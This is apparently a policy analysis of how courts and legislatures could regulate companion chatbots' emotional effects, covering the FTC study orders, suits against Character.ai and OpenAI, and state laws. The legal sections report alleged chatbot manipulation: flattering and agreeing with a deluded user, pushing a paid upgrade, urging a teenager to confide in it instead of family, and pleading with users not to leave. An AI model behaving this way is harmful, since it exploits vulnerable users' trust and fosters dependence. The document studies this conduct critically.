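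The time limits seem to reflect that bargaining. Meta's limit falls from two hours to one if competitors such as TikTok accept similar terms. A limit based on evidence about when use becomes harmful would not depend on what competitors do. Meta presumably had a sensible commercial reason for the condition, which was to avoid losing teenagers to other apps.

Federal rules of evidence generally bar a party from using a settlement to prove that the disputed claim was valid. The thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), and those plaintiffs must still prove their cases.

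The settlement could produce useful evidence later. Meta has six months to make the product changes, so researchers will be able to compare teenagers before and after. But several features will change at about the same time and for nearly everybody. If teenagers start to sleep better, it will be hard to say whether the time limit, the overnight block or the lack of notifications caused it.

### Which evidence carried the most weight

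Juries do not explain their verdicts, so the ranking below has to rely on the New Mexico judgment and on what lawyers made central to their cases. It reflects how much each kind of evidence seems to have contributed, not how good it is scientifically.

| Rank | Evidence | What it was best at proving | Would a chatbot company hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal documents and staff warnings | What the company intended and knew | Probably, unless nobody wrote about the tactic |
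| 2 | Expert analysis of surveys and published research | That a type of product harms a population | No |
| 3 | Testimony from users, clinicians and teachers | Who was hurt, and by which product | No, but its chat logs may contain users' own accounts |
| 4 | Usage and click data | How many people were exposed, and how heavily | Yes, in great detail |
| 5 | Complaints and refund requests | Harm that users notice, above all lost money | Yes, but probably few about emotional tactics |
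| 6 | Decoy accounts | What the product does to a certain kind of user | No, but an enforcer can create them |
| 7 | Experiments that isolate one feature | That the feature itself causes the effect | Perhaps, though mostly on engagement |

Internal documents mattered in cases about money and in cases about mental health, but they may be harder to find for a chatbot. People at Meta had to decide to send notifications, and people at Amazon had to design the cancellation pages, so there were meetings and memos. A language model can generate a plea to stay when a user says goodbye, even if nobody at the company discussed such pleas. An enforcer might then look for documents about the training goals, or for messages in which staff noticed the pleas and decided to keep them.

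Chatbot companies have better usage data than Amazon or Meta did. Amazon's records could show that a customer clicked a button but not why. A companion chatbot's logs may include messages in which a user says they feel bad about leaving, have not slept, or have cancelled plans with a friend. These messages are more informative than session length, but people exaggerate and role-play with companions, and an enforcer who reads the messages intrudes on very private conversations.

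In a case about companion chatbots, the population evidence would be hardest to replace. Ward could compare New Mexico's students because the state already surveyed them about social media. A survey would need to include questions about chatbots years before a lawsuit, and those questions would have to distinguish companions from general assistants. Teachers would also be less useful witnesses. They see pupils looking at Instagram in class and hear about the fights that follow, but they may see no sign of a pupil's midnight conversation with a companion.

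Experiments played little part in these cases. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on algorithms who testified for New Mexico, found that Meta commonly relied on very short-term experiments, which are good at detecting a few extra minutes of use but not depression. A chatbot company could run a longer experiment at fairly low cost, comparing users who receive the plea with users who don't.

A companion app company also has a reason not to run the comparison that would show a plea's effect on users. Meta's research on teenagers became some of the strongest evidence against Meta, so a lawyer advising such a company could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to run it. Courts can order a company to hand over a study but usually cannot punish it for not doing one. Unless a legislature or regulator requires the comparison, the best evidence about a plea's effect may never exist.

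## Evidence in cases against chatbot companies

No court or regulator appears to have ruled that a chatbot company broke the law by making its users emotionally dependent. Several complaints allege this, most recently against OpenAI. Italy fined Replika's maker, but over personal data and age checks, and the families who sued Character.ai settled before trial.

| Action | Main grounds | Stage | Emotional effect on users |
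|---|---|---|---|
| Families' suits against Character.ai, from October 2024 | Design, missing warnings, harmful content | Settled | Alleged, never tried |
| FTC referral of Snap's My AI, January 2025 | Not public | No known lawsuit | Unknown |
| Complaint to the FTC about Replika, January 2025 | Deception, design | No known action | Alleged |
| Italian fine on Replika's maker, 2025 | Data protection, age checks | Regulator's finding | Not a ground for the fine |
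| FTC orders to seven companies, September 2025 | None, since it is a study | No known findings | Companies must hand over their own tests |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI, June 2026 | Deception, design, harmful content, children's data | Pending | Alleged |
| Eight states' suits against OpenAI, October 2026 | Deception about safety, harmful content | Pending | Alleged |
| 40 attorneys general in Character.ai's bankruptcy, October 2026 | Data protection, child safety | Notice to the court | Background to the filing |

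### The FTC's orders to seven companies

On September 10, 2025, the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies to answer detailed questions about their companion products and provide the results of their own experiments. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.ai), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders are part of a study, for which the agency can demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

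In its *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information*, the FTC set out to learn how companies "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts" before and after release, and how they make money from engagement. According to PPC Land, each company had 45 days to hand over its research, including A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users. Each also had to supply monthly figures on revenue, complaints, and the length and frequency of chats, broken down by age group.

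The orders define negative impacts as any actual or potential adverse effects of a chatbot's outputs, design or patterns of use. If a chatbot pleaded with users to stay when they said goodbye, and this made them dependent, it would count even if the wording was innocent.

The FTC started the study because of media reports, not its own measurements. The examples in its resolution are mostly about content, such as instructions for violence and indecent role-play with minors. The commissioners mention that companion chatbots talk like a trusted friend, but mainly because this may lead children to reveal personal information.

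However, the companies do not have to run new tests. The recipients also do not include the makers of most specialist companion apps. Of the six apps whose goodbyes De Freitas and colleagues audited, only Character.ai belongs to one of the seven companies.

The FTC does not appear to have published findings or brought a case based on the answers. Even a published report might not reveal which company's tactic had which effect, because the agency will aggregate or anonymise confidential information.

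### Two earlier matters at the FTC

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint about Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department. The agency said it had reason to believe that Snap was breaking the law or about to, and that the chatbot posed risks to young users. "Reason to believe" is the standard for starting a case and does not establish that anyone broke the law.

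Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the complaint misapplied the FTC Act and conflicted with the First Amendment. He became chairman a few days later, and the Justice Department does not appear to have filed the complaint. Its text is still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it concerned emotional tactics, harmful answers or something else, or whether Ferguson's objection was sound. Snap was among the companies that received orders under his chairmanship eight months later, so he did not oppose all scrutiny of My AI.

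The complaint about Replika is much closer to a case about emotional effect. Three advocacy groups, the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, sent it to the FTC in the same month. They alleged that Replika's maker, Luka, advertised deceptively to vulnerable people and designed the companion to foster emotional dependence. One alleged tactic was offering paid upgrades at emotionally or sexually charged moments.

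An investigator could test that allegation fairly easily with Luka's records by comparing how often users buy an upgrade when the offer comes at an emotional moment and when it comes at a random one. The result would show whether the timing affects purchases, but not that the users who paid were dependent.

Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, and the agency does not have to act on it or explain why it hasn't. The FTC appears to have taken no public action against Luka in response to the complaint, and it did not send Luka one of the September orders, but this does not mean the agency found the allegations false.

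### Italy's fine on Replika

When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked Replika from using Italians' data in February 2023, it said the app's influence on users' moods could increase the risks to children and emotionally fragile people.

The €5 million fine that followed in 2025 was based on different grounds. The Garante found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data, that its privacy policy was inadequate, and that it had no effective way to check ages, although Luka said minors could not use the app. The authority could establish all of this by reading Luka's documents and trying to sign up, without measuring whether anyone had become attached to the chatbot.

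These findings make the fine stronger evidence than an allegation or a settlement, but they aren't about Replika's emotional effect on users. Luka could fix every fault that the Garante punished, including the unclear privacy notice, without changing the affectionate messages Replika sends to adults who depend on it.

Age checks indirectly reduce emotional harm, because a child who can't open an account can't become attached to the companion. Data protection law may therefore be a useful substitute for regulating emotional effects on children, but it does very little for adults who willingly share their data.

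### The families' cases against Character.ai

The best-known case about a companion chatbot is a wrongful death suit that Megan Garcia filed in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that a Character.ai chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Her main claims were defective design, failure to warn families, and negligence.

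These claims involve an emotional effect but don't depend on it alone. A jury might have decided for Garcia because the chatbot sent sexual messages to a child or responded badly to talk of suicide. The jury could have done so without deciding whether the boy was emotionally dependent on the chatbot, or whether that dependence contributed to his death.

In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A judge making this kind of ruling assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding that the chatbot had harmed him.

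In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which had licensed the company's technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and families from Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. No jury had heard the families' experts or the company's alternative explanations, so no court ruled in these cases on whether the chatbots caused the deaths and injuries.

The families had an unusual advantage in their evidence because the relationships they complained about took place in writing. Plaintiffs in social media cases usually have to reconstruct what a teenager saw and felt.

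### The states and the bankruptcy

Texas opened an inquiry into Character.ai in December 2024 and widened it in August 2025 to cover chatbots that companies marketed as mental health services, as PPC Land notes. Kentucky sued Character.ai in January 2026, accusing it of endangering and manipulating children. That case does not appear to have reached judgment before the company filed for bankruptcy in October.

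On October 14, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes an investigation by several states that identified "potential consumer protection and privacy violations". The states had not proved any violation in court. *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) is blunter, alleging that the chatbots posed as licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexualised and violent conduct, and encouraged children to use illegal drugs and hide things from their parents. Except for the one about secrecy, these accusations are mainly about content and deception.

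The notice is mostly about a sale of Character.ai. The company holds users' private conversations about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. It voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, and the attorneys general worry that a buyer could lift these restrictions. They reserved the right to challenge a sale and to ask for more protection of users' data.

Users' conversations are probably the best surviving evidence of how they became attached to companion chatbots over months or years. Selling the records to a new owner could expose users' most private confessions, but deleting them would make it almost impossible to study the attachment later. A court could address both problems by having an independent custodian keep the records and allow only approved research on them with names removed, though a long confession may still identify the person who wrote it.

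### What Florida alleges against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. None of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) is about emotional dependence alone. The complaint raises dependence along with many other issues, including mass shootings, fatal drug advice, invented legal cases and children's data. The Miami Herald describes the suit as portraying ChatGPT as a product "deliberately designed to foster emotional dependence", which is a fair description of one theme.

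| Count | Claim | What Florida alleges about dependence or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Unfair and unconscionable practices | Features promote compulsive, prolonged use, and ChatGPT pretends to have emotions to earn trust and engagement |
| 3 | Deceptive practices | "I" and emotive language misrepresent ChatGPT as human, and OpenAI hid the risk of addiction |
| 4 | Unlawful collection of children's data | Nothing specific |
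| 5 | Negligence | Use has caused "mental and emotional harm" |
| 6 | Gross negligence | OpenAI knew or should have known of a great danger of addiction |
| 7 and 8 | Defective design and failure to warn | Ordinary users would not expect behavioural addiction in teenagers, and OpenAI did not warn of it |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI called ChatGPT safe for teenagers although it can cause addiction |
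| 10 | Public nuisance | Addiction is among the harms to public health |

Eight of the ten counts in Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI mention addiction or compulsive use, but the state could win on nearly all of them without proving either. For example, the state could use dangerous medical answers to show that OpenAI's claims of safety were false.

The penalties also make deception an attractive claim for states to bring. Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If the invented app's million users were all American and spread across the country in proportion to population, about 70,000 would live in Florida, and the plea would have made about 700 of them dependent. If the company had falsely told every user that the app was safe, and a court counted one violation per user, the maximum penalty would be $700 million. If the court counted only the users whom the plea made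 dependent, the maximum would be $7 million, and the state would first have to prove that effect.

Florida's test for unfairness is also looser than the federal one and, like North Carolina's, can cover immoral or oppressive practices. The state alleges that OpenAI's conduct meets the federal requirements as well, and argues that users could not avoid the harm because OpenAI did not tell them about it.

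In several places, though, Florida claims that the dangers outweigh "any benefits of ChatGPT use". That is much harder to argue than that a single feature, such as pretending to have feelings, does more harm than good.

### Florida's evidence of dependence

Florida draws its evidence on dependence mostly from published studies, news reports and other people's lawsuits. It pleads everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief", a standard phrase for facts that a party believes but doesn't know first-hand. This is normal because a complaint is filed before the other side hands over its documents.

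Researchers at Drexel University read teenagers' online posts about chatbots and found all six signs associated with behavioural addiction: conflict, salience, withdrawal, tolerance, relapse and mood changes. Some teenagers described lost sleep, trouble at school and strained relationships, which are the kinds of harm that distinguish dependence from attachment. But people who post about a problem are not typical users, and the study was about companion chatbots, whereas ChatGPT is a general assistant.

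In a Florida Atlantic University survey, 23% of teenagers who use chatbots said they had felt manipulated or pressured. This is more direct evidence of how a tactic feels, but the survey covers all chatbots and doesn't show what the teenagers did as a result.

Florida also relies on the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, which did study the product at issue. The complaint reports the link between heavy use and dependence but omits that the randomly assigned conditions had no significant effect. OpenAI's lawyers will raise this omission.

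Florida alleges that about half of users turned to AI for "psychological support" in the past year, which also seems too high. Pew's survey found that half of American adults use chatbots and 10% of all adults use them for emotional support or advice, which suggests the share is about one in five users.

The state cites ChatGPT's agreeableness as evidence that it draws people in. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 conversations and found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This is weak evidence of manipulation, since the right answer to many ordinary requests is yes.

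The case of Allan Brooks is stronger. Over several weeks, Brooks came to believe that he and ChatGPT had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told Brooks to upgrade to a paid subscription to develop the theory, and that he immediately did. If true, this is one of the few examples in these cases of a suspected tactic leading to a recorded payment. However, it is one man's experience, and his main injury was the delusion rather than the payment.

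Emotional tactics and harmful content can overlap, as in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI in 2025 after his death. Florida alleges that ChatGPT helped Raine plan his suicide, which any sensible content rule would forbid. It also quotes ChatGPT urging him to make their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". Those words would be harmless in many settings, but they encouraged an isolated boy to confide in software instead of his family. A jury shocked by the help with planning might never need to consider how that message affected him.

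In the case brought by Raine's parents, OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death, arguing that he misused the product and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The number of referrals is relevant to whether OpenAI took precautions, but it doesn't establish whether Raine had come to depend on the chatbot.

Internal documents seem to have been the most influential evidence against Meta, but Florida has little evidence of this kind against OpenAI. It cites staff complaints that OpenAI squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into a week. The complaints suggest carelessness, but they don't show that anyone at OpenAI wanted users to become dependent or had measured whether they did.

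OpenAI came closest to an admission when it said publicly that GPT-4o's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It was describing an update from late April 2025, about two weeks after Raine died, so the statement is poor evidence about his conversations, although Florida links it to the version he used.

### Eight more states, and OpenAI's reply

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share the same lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical. The eight suits are therefore closer to a single argument than to eight independent investigations.

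The main allegation, which Zweifel-Keegan describes as shared across the cases, is that OpenAI broke laws on unfair and deceptive practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa objects to missing warnings and restrictions, and to answers that gave false medical advice or encouraged violence or self-harm. Some of Iowa's evidence comes from parents' lawsuits, whose claims are also unproved.

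The states connect these answers to an emotional tactic. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the further allegation that ChatGPT abuses that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the chatbot of acting as a "fake friend" to children.

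Under this theory, emotion matters only because it leads to a physical or psychiatric injury. The states therefore need evidence that the friendly manner increased trust and that this trust made people follow advice they would otherwise have ignored. Evidence that ChatGPT sometimes gives dangerous advice doesn't support either claim.

A randomised test could check the first link, and perhaps part of the second. Researchers could give two groups the same mildly bad advice about a harmless subject, such as planning a route, in a warm tone for one group and a neutral tone for the other. If more people followed the warm version, the states would have some evidence that a warm tone makes people less careful. Researchers could not ethically run the same test with advice about drugs or suicide, so a court would have to decide how far the result applies to more serious decisions.

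OpenAI's public reply cites parental controls, break reminders, protections for different ages and ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features introduced in August 2026. It does not address the alleged link between friendliness and trust. The company said that "no system can be perfect" but that it would work with experts on further safeguards. The existing measures could help OpenAI show that it takes reasonable care now, but most of them are for minors, and the states also complain about harm to adults. The measures also don't show whether ChatGPT's manner made people dependent before OpenAI added these protections.

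The states want penalties, damages, and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI, which has little to do with emotional dependence. California's later suit is even less related to emotional dependence. The state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

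If any of these cases reaches discovery, the states can demand records of OpenAI's internal experiments. The late-April update would be a good place to start, because OpenAI withdrew it within days of releasing it. The company's records should show whether people talked for longer, returned more often or bought more subscriptions while ChatGPT was at its most flattering, and whether this stopped when OpenAI withdrew the update. Most people wouldn't become dependent in a few days, but that may be enough time to show whether flattery keeps them talking.

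## Counting who is wrongly caught and who is missed

Even with good evidence, an enforcer needs a law that covers the right products. Laws about emotional effects can restrict harmless chatbots (over-inclusion) or fail to cover harmful ones (under-inclusion), and a single sentence of a law can do both.

### Five products that work by causing feelings

Suppose a law restricted every chatbot whose replies are "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". The Washington State Legislature used this phrase only to limit two exclusions from its law, but a drafter could easily make it the main test. Each of the five products below could exist in a harmless or a harmful version.

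| Product | What the harmless version makes users feel | What a harmful version might do |
|---|---|---|
| Grief-support bot | Sadness, then some relief | Imitate the dead person and beg the user to keep visiting |
| Language tutor that praises | Pride | Say it will be lonely if the learner skips a day |
| Interactive fiction | Fear, sorrow, love | Kill a beloved character unless the reader pays tonight |
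| Therapy tool | Distress, then calm | Discourage the user from seeing a human therapist |
| Warm customer-service agent | Relief, gratitude | Make the customer feel guilty for cancelling |

The test covers all ten versions because these products cause feelings even when they work properly. A grief-support bot, for example, has to affect at least some of its users emotionally to do its job.

Existing laws exempt some of the harmless versions. California exempts chatbots used solely for customer service, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*, and attaches no condition about customers' emotions. A hotel's friendly chatbot that remembers returning guests could therefore be exempt in California and covered in Washington. Zweifel-Keegan warns that a chatbot used to build brand loyalty may easily fall within Washington's definition.

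Washington exempts narrow teaching tools in school or instructional settings, but the exemption may not cover a tutoring app that a teenager downloads at home and that also chats about the weekend. The law restricts certain techniques with minors, including statements designed to suggest that the minor "needs to return frequently". A daily reminder to practise Spanish arguably does that, although the company could reply that the reminder doesn't prolong an emotional relationship.

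Interactive fiction loses Washington's video-game exclusion if it can discuss mental health or self-harm. The duties might therefore apply to a story about a friend's suicide but not to one about killing dragons.

Bills in Pennsylvania and Louisiana define therapy tools separately. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026), they cover a system only if it simulates a therapist's conversation and also gives users a reasonable belief that they are receiving treatment. This is a much better test than whether the user feels something. The choice of test matters because therapeutic chatbots have more randomised trials behind them than companion chatbots do, according to the review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, although their results vary.

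No exclusion in Washington's law obviously fits the grief-support bot. For adult users, however, the law mainly requires the bot to disclose that it is software and to have a protocol for suicidal users, which it ought to have anyway. Covering the bot by mistake does little harm when the duties are this light. The same definition would do far more harm in a law that banned the product or limited its warmth.

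### The complaints about vagueness and overreach

Some supporters of regulation also dislike the wording about emotion. In *(Maryland) H.B. 952*, testimony on a companion-chatbot bill, the privacy group EPIC argues that people would have to guess which outputs are likely to cause an emotional response. Even a sunny forecast pleases some people and disappoints others. Pinto and Nalaschi (2026), in *Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill with Private Right of Action*, add that Washington's law doesn't specify what counts as emotional, who will measure it or how.

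A legislature could make the law less vague by counting only the average user's reaction, or by specifying a mood questionnaire and a cutoff score. Neither change would make the law narrower, because the average user of a grief-support bot does feel sad and would report that on a questionnaire.

Technology companies argue more broadly that these laws overreach. CCIA (2026), a trade association, told Washington's legislature that the phrase "personal or emotion-based questions" in a related Senate bill might cover customer service, productivity tools and wellness apps that ask about a user's goals. It also warned that companies facing unclear duties may decide it is safest to shut minors out, even from educational services. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* makes the same prediction about a "duty of loyalty" in a North Carolina bill. TechNet (2026), another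 trade association, complained that a Rhode Island bill could cover research tools and software for employees.

These groups represent or favour the companies that would have to comply, which is a reason to discount their predictions somewhat. The enacted Washington law does not contain the phrase CCIA attacked. Pinto and Nalaschi also point out that an earlier Washington privacy law with a similar right to sue has not produced the flood of lawsuits people expected. But the fear of overcorrection has some basis, since Alibaba and ByteDance switched off persona features when China's rules took effect.

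### What a broad law could cost lonely users

Overcorrection would matter most if companions help people who have few alternatives. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that they do. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, about 1,100 people rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale every day for a week, and those who talked to a companion reported that it fell by an average of 16 points, according to To Vima. The benefit seemed to come mainly from feeling heard, and a company could easily weaken that feeling by making its chatbot less attentive.

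Larger and longer trials are less encouraging. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly assigned group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Compared with a control group that carried on as usual, they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants. In a two-week trial with 296 students, texting a randomly chosen student reduced loneliness, but a supportive chatbot did no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal (UBC Psychology, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*).

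These results can all be true. A conversation may relieve loneliness for an evening and also take the place of a dinner with friends. The French participants were also asked by researchers to confide in AI, and may have gained less from it than someone who seeks out a companion.

The evidence on older people, who might gain the most, is weak. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but loneliness can fall during a pilot for other reasons. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three randomised trials with 190 participants and finds no significant reduction in loneliness. The 95% confidence interval includes both a huge benefit and a large harm, so it is still unclear whether these agents help.

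The possible benefits are a good reason not to ban warmth or attachment for adults, but they do little to justify exempting companion apps altogether, because an app could provide attentive conversation all evening without trying to stop the user from leaving.

### Who a narrow law misses

A law limited to companion products would miss most emotional use of AI. In a survey before their longer trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used products designed for companionship.

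A newer British survey suggests that companion products reach more people than that. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 20.2% of respondents had tried a companion platform, and 44% of those, about 9% of the sample, used one at least weekly. The question did not cover their reasons, so some may have wanted only entertainment. Either way, general assistants remain too important to leave out.

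Whether a law covers general assistants depends on how it defines a companion. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* distinguishes definitions based on what a system can do, how it behaves, and what its maker designed or marketed it for. A general assistant can most easily fall outside a definition based on design or marketing, such as the one in the proposed federal GUARD Act. Most enacted state laws exempt systems whose primary purpose is something other than companionship, according to MultiState.

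Even on a companion platform, users' motives are a poor guide to how they relate to the chatbot. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.ai users in which just under 12% gave companionship as their main motive, but slightly over half described their chatbot in terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Shi and colleagues argue that people often stumble into emotional support, as when someone asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. They would define the law's scope by what systems do in practice.

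A broader definition can reintroduce vagueness, though. California's definition covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", according to the California State Assembly. That could well include ChatGPT, but EPIC objects to the same phrase in the Maryland bill because nobody has defined "social needs". EPIC also thinks the Maryland definition is too narrow, because it leaves out chatbots that do similar harm.

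Participants in the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so even a definition based on emotional use would miss some of their loneliness. That harm probably needs a different remedy.

Washington and Oregon also leave adults unprotected, because they restrict emotional tactics only for minors. The Nexus of Privacy's *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots)* urged Washington to protect users of all ages. If one in ten users of the invented app were a minor (another invented figure) and the plea affected all ages equally, a ban on using it with minors would prevent 1,000 of the 10,000 extra cases of dependence.

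It would prevent even fewer if some teenagers claimed to be adults. The Reason Foundation complains that Washington's bill left unclear what a company must do to find out a user's age, and expects companies either to collect too much personal information or to restrict all users.

An enforcer who inspects single sessions can miss harm that builds up slowly. Kirk and colleagues found that daily conversations with a warm chatbot for a month affected people's wish for AI companionship, while a single conversation had no effect a month later. People who discussed emotional matters also relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but hours of daily use made no difference to the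 effect. People with older accounts may differ in other ways, but the finding is a reason to look at more than recent hours of use.

Some affected users will never complain. The French participants rated their AI conversations as enjoyable even as their loneliness rose, and they couldn't know how the month would have gone without the chatbot. Officials could also make the opposite mistake and declare contented people harmed because they disapprove of the relationship. The definition of emotional dependence gives some protection against this because it requires harm or lost support.

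### Screening a million users

A company could look for dependent users by screening everyone with a questionnaire or a classifier that reads their messages. The test's sensitivity is the share of dependent users it flags. Its specificity is the share of other users it correctly leaves alone. Suppose the invented app, with its plea on, uses a test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity (also invented figures):

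- Of the 30,000 dependent users, the test flags 24,000 and misses 6,000.
- Of the 970,000 other users, it wrongly flags 48,500.
- It therefore flags 72,500 people, of whom only 24,000, or 33%, are dependent.

The test is fairly accurate, but users who are not dependent outnumber those who are by 32 to 1, so most flags come from the small share of non-dependent users it wrongly flags.

The company can change the score at which the test flags someone. The table shows the effect of doing so, assuming that dependent users' scores and other users' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

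| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Dependent users missed | Others wrongly flagged | Share of flagged users who are dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 80% | 1,500 | 194,000 | 13% |
| Middle | 80% | 95% | 6,000 | 48,500 | 33% |
| High | 56% | 99% | 13,200 | 9,700 | 63% |

The right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged user. If they only see a suggestion to take a break, the low threshold may be acceptable, because a needless suggestion does little harm. If they lose access to their companion, even the high threshold would wrongly cut off nearly 10,000 people.

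If the 72,500 people flagged took a second test that was equally accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, 89% of those flagged twice would be dependent, but the number of dependent users missed would rise to 10,800. In practice, two tests often make the same mistakes, because both may flag a heavy role-player as dependent. A second test also means looking more closely at people's private lives.

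A test that is too unreliable to label one person can still show what the plea does to a group. With the plea off, 20,000 users are dependent and the test flags 65,000. Turning the plea on therefore adds 7,500 flags, although it adds 10,000 dependent users. An enforcer who knows the error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

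That gives (0.0725 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 3% with the plea on and (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 2% with it off.

The errors still increase the number of people a trial needs. Detecting the difference between 7.25% and 6.5% takes about 17,800 people per group, compared with 3,800 for a perfect test. The correction is also valid only if the plea doesn't change the error rates. It could change them if users respond with affectionate messages that a classifier mistakes for dependence.

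### Precise rules or open standards

A legislature could write "no chatbot may plead with a user who says goodbye" or "no chatbot may unfairly exploit a user's emotions". Lawyers call the first a rule, because it settles what is forbidden before anybody acts, and the second a standard, because it leaves much of that decision to a judge afterwards.

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of the two approaches. A rule costs more to write because someone has to investigate the problem in advance. A standard costs more to apply because companies must pay for advice or guess, and courts must work out its meaning in each case. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often and in much the same way, while standards suit rare or varied conduct.

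By that reasoning, a precise rule should govern farewell pleas, because users say goodbye to chatbots constantly and courts would waste effort deciding again and again whether a plea is unfair. A standard is better for tactics that nobody has thought of yet. Kaplow also argues that it is misleading to blame rules as such for catching the wrong people, since a rule can contain as many exceptions as a judge would recognise. For example, the rule about pleas could exempt a chatbot that is checking whether a user is safe.

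Companies don't consistently prefer clear rules or flexible standards. TechNet wants clear exclusions from the definition of a companion, but asks for a "reasonable efforts" standard for detecting users at risk. The second request is sensible because no detection system is perfect. Together, the two requests would also give companies certainty about whether the law covers them and flexibility about what they must do if it does.

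### Companies that optimise for the metric

An effect-based law can be as precise as any other if it sets a numerical limit, such as "no more than 2% of users may be emotionally dependent". This is performance-based regulation, in which the law sets a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. The company may know better than any legislator which feature causes the dependence and how to fix it cheaply.

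Regulating by effect often disappoints, and the legal scholar Cary Coglianese has studied why. It works only if the regulator can measure the result that matters, and companies have a reason to improve the measured score rather than the result itself. *The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) examines makers of diesel engines that met emissions limits in official tests but polluted far more on the road. Volkswagen did this with software that detected when a test was under way.

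A chatbot company could cheat more subtly. Suppose the invented app had to reduce dependence from 3% to 2%. It could use a free quiz to attract 500,000 casual users who weren't dependent. The 30,000 dependent users would then be 2% of 1.5 million, and the company would comply without helping anyone. It could also close the accounts of its loneliest customers. If the official questionnaire measured sadness at the end of the week, the company could train the chatbot to be more cheerful then.

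A limit on how many extra users a feature makes dependent would close the free-quiz loophole, because the plea would still make 10,000 more users dependent. But a fixed number would be much stricter for large apps than for small ones. Regulators could also vary the questions and keep some secret, but honest companies would then know less about how to comply.

### Four repairs

Each of these repairs reduces one kind of error and creates another.

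| Repair | Error it reduces | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|
| List of presumed violations | Known tactics escape because their effects are costly to prove | Harmless uses of a listed tactic are caught, and unlisted tactics escape |
| Safe harbour for tested products | Warm but harmless products are caught | Harmful products escape after a weak or outdated test |
| Effect joined to a means | Fiction, tutors and grief-support bots are caught for causing feelings | Dependence that grows without any trick escapes |
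| Duties to test and report | Slow harm and harm to contented users go unnoticed | Harmless companies bear costs, and misleading figures reassure regulators |

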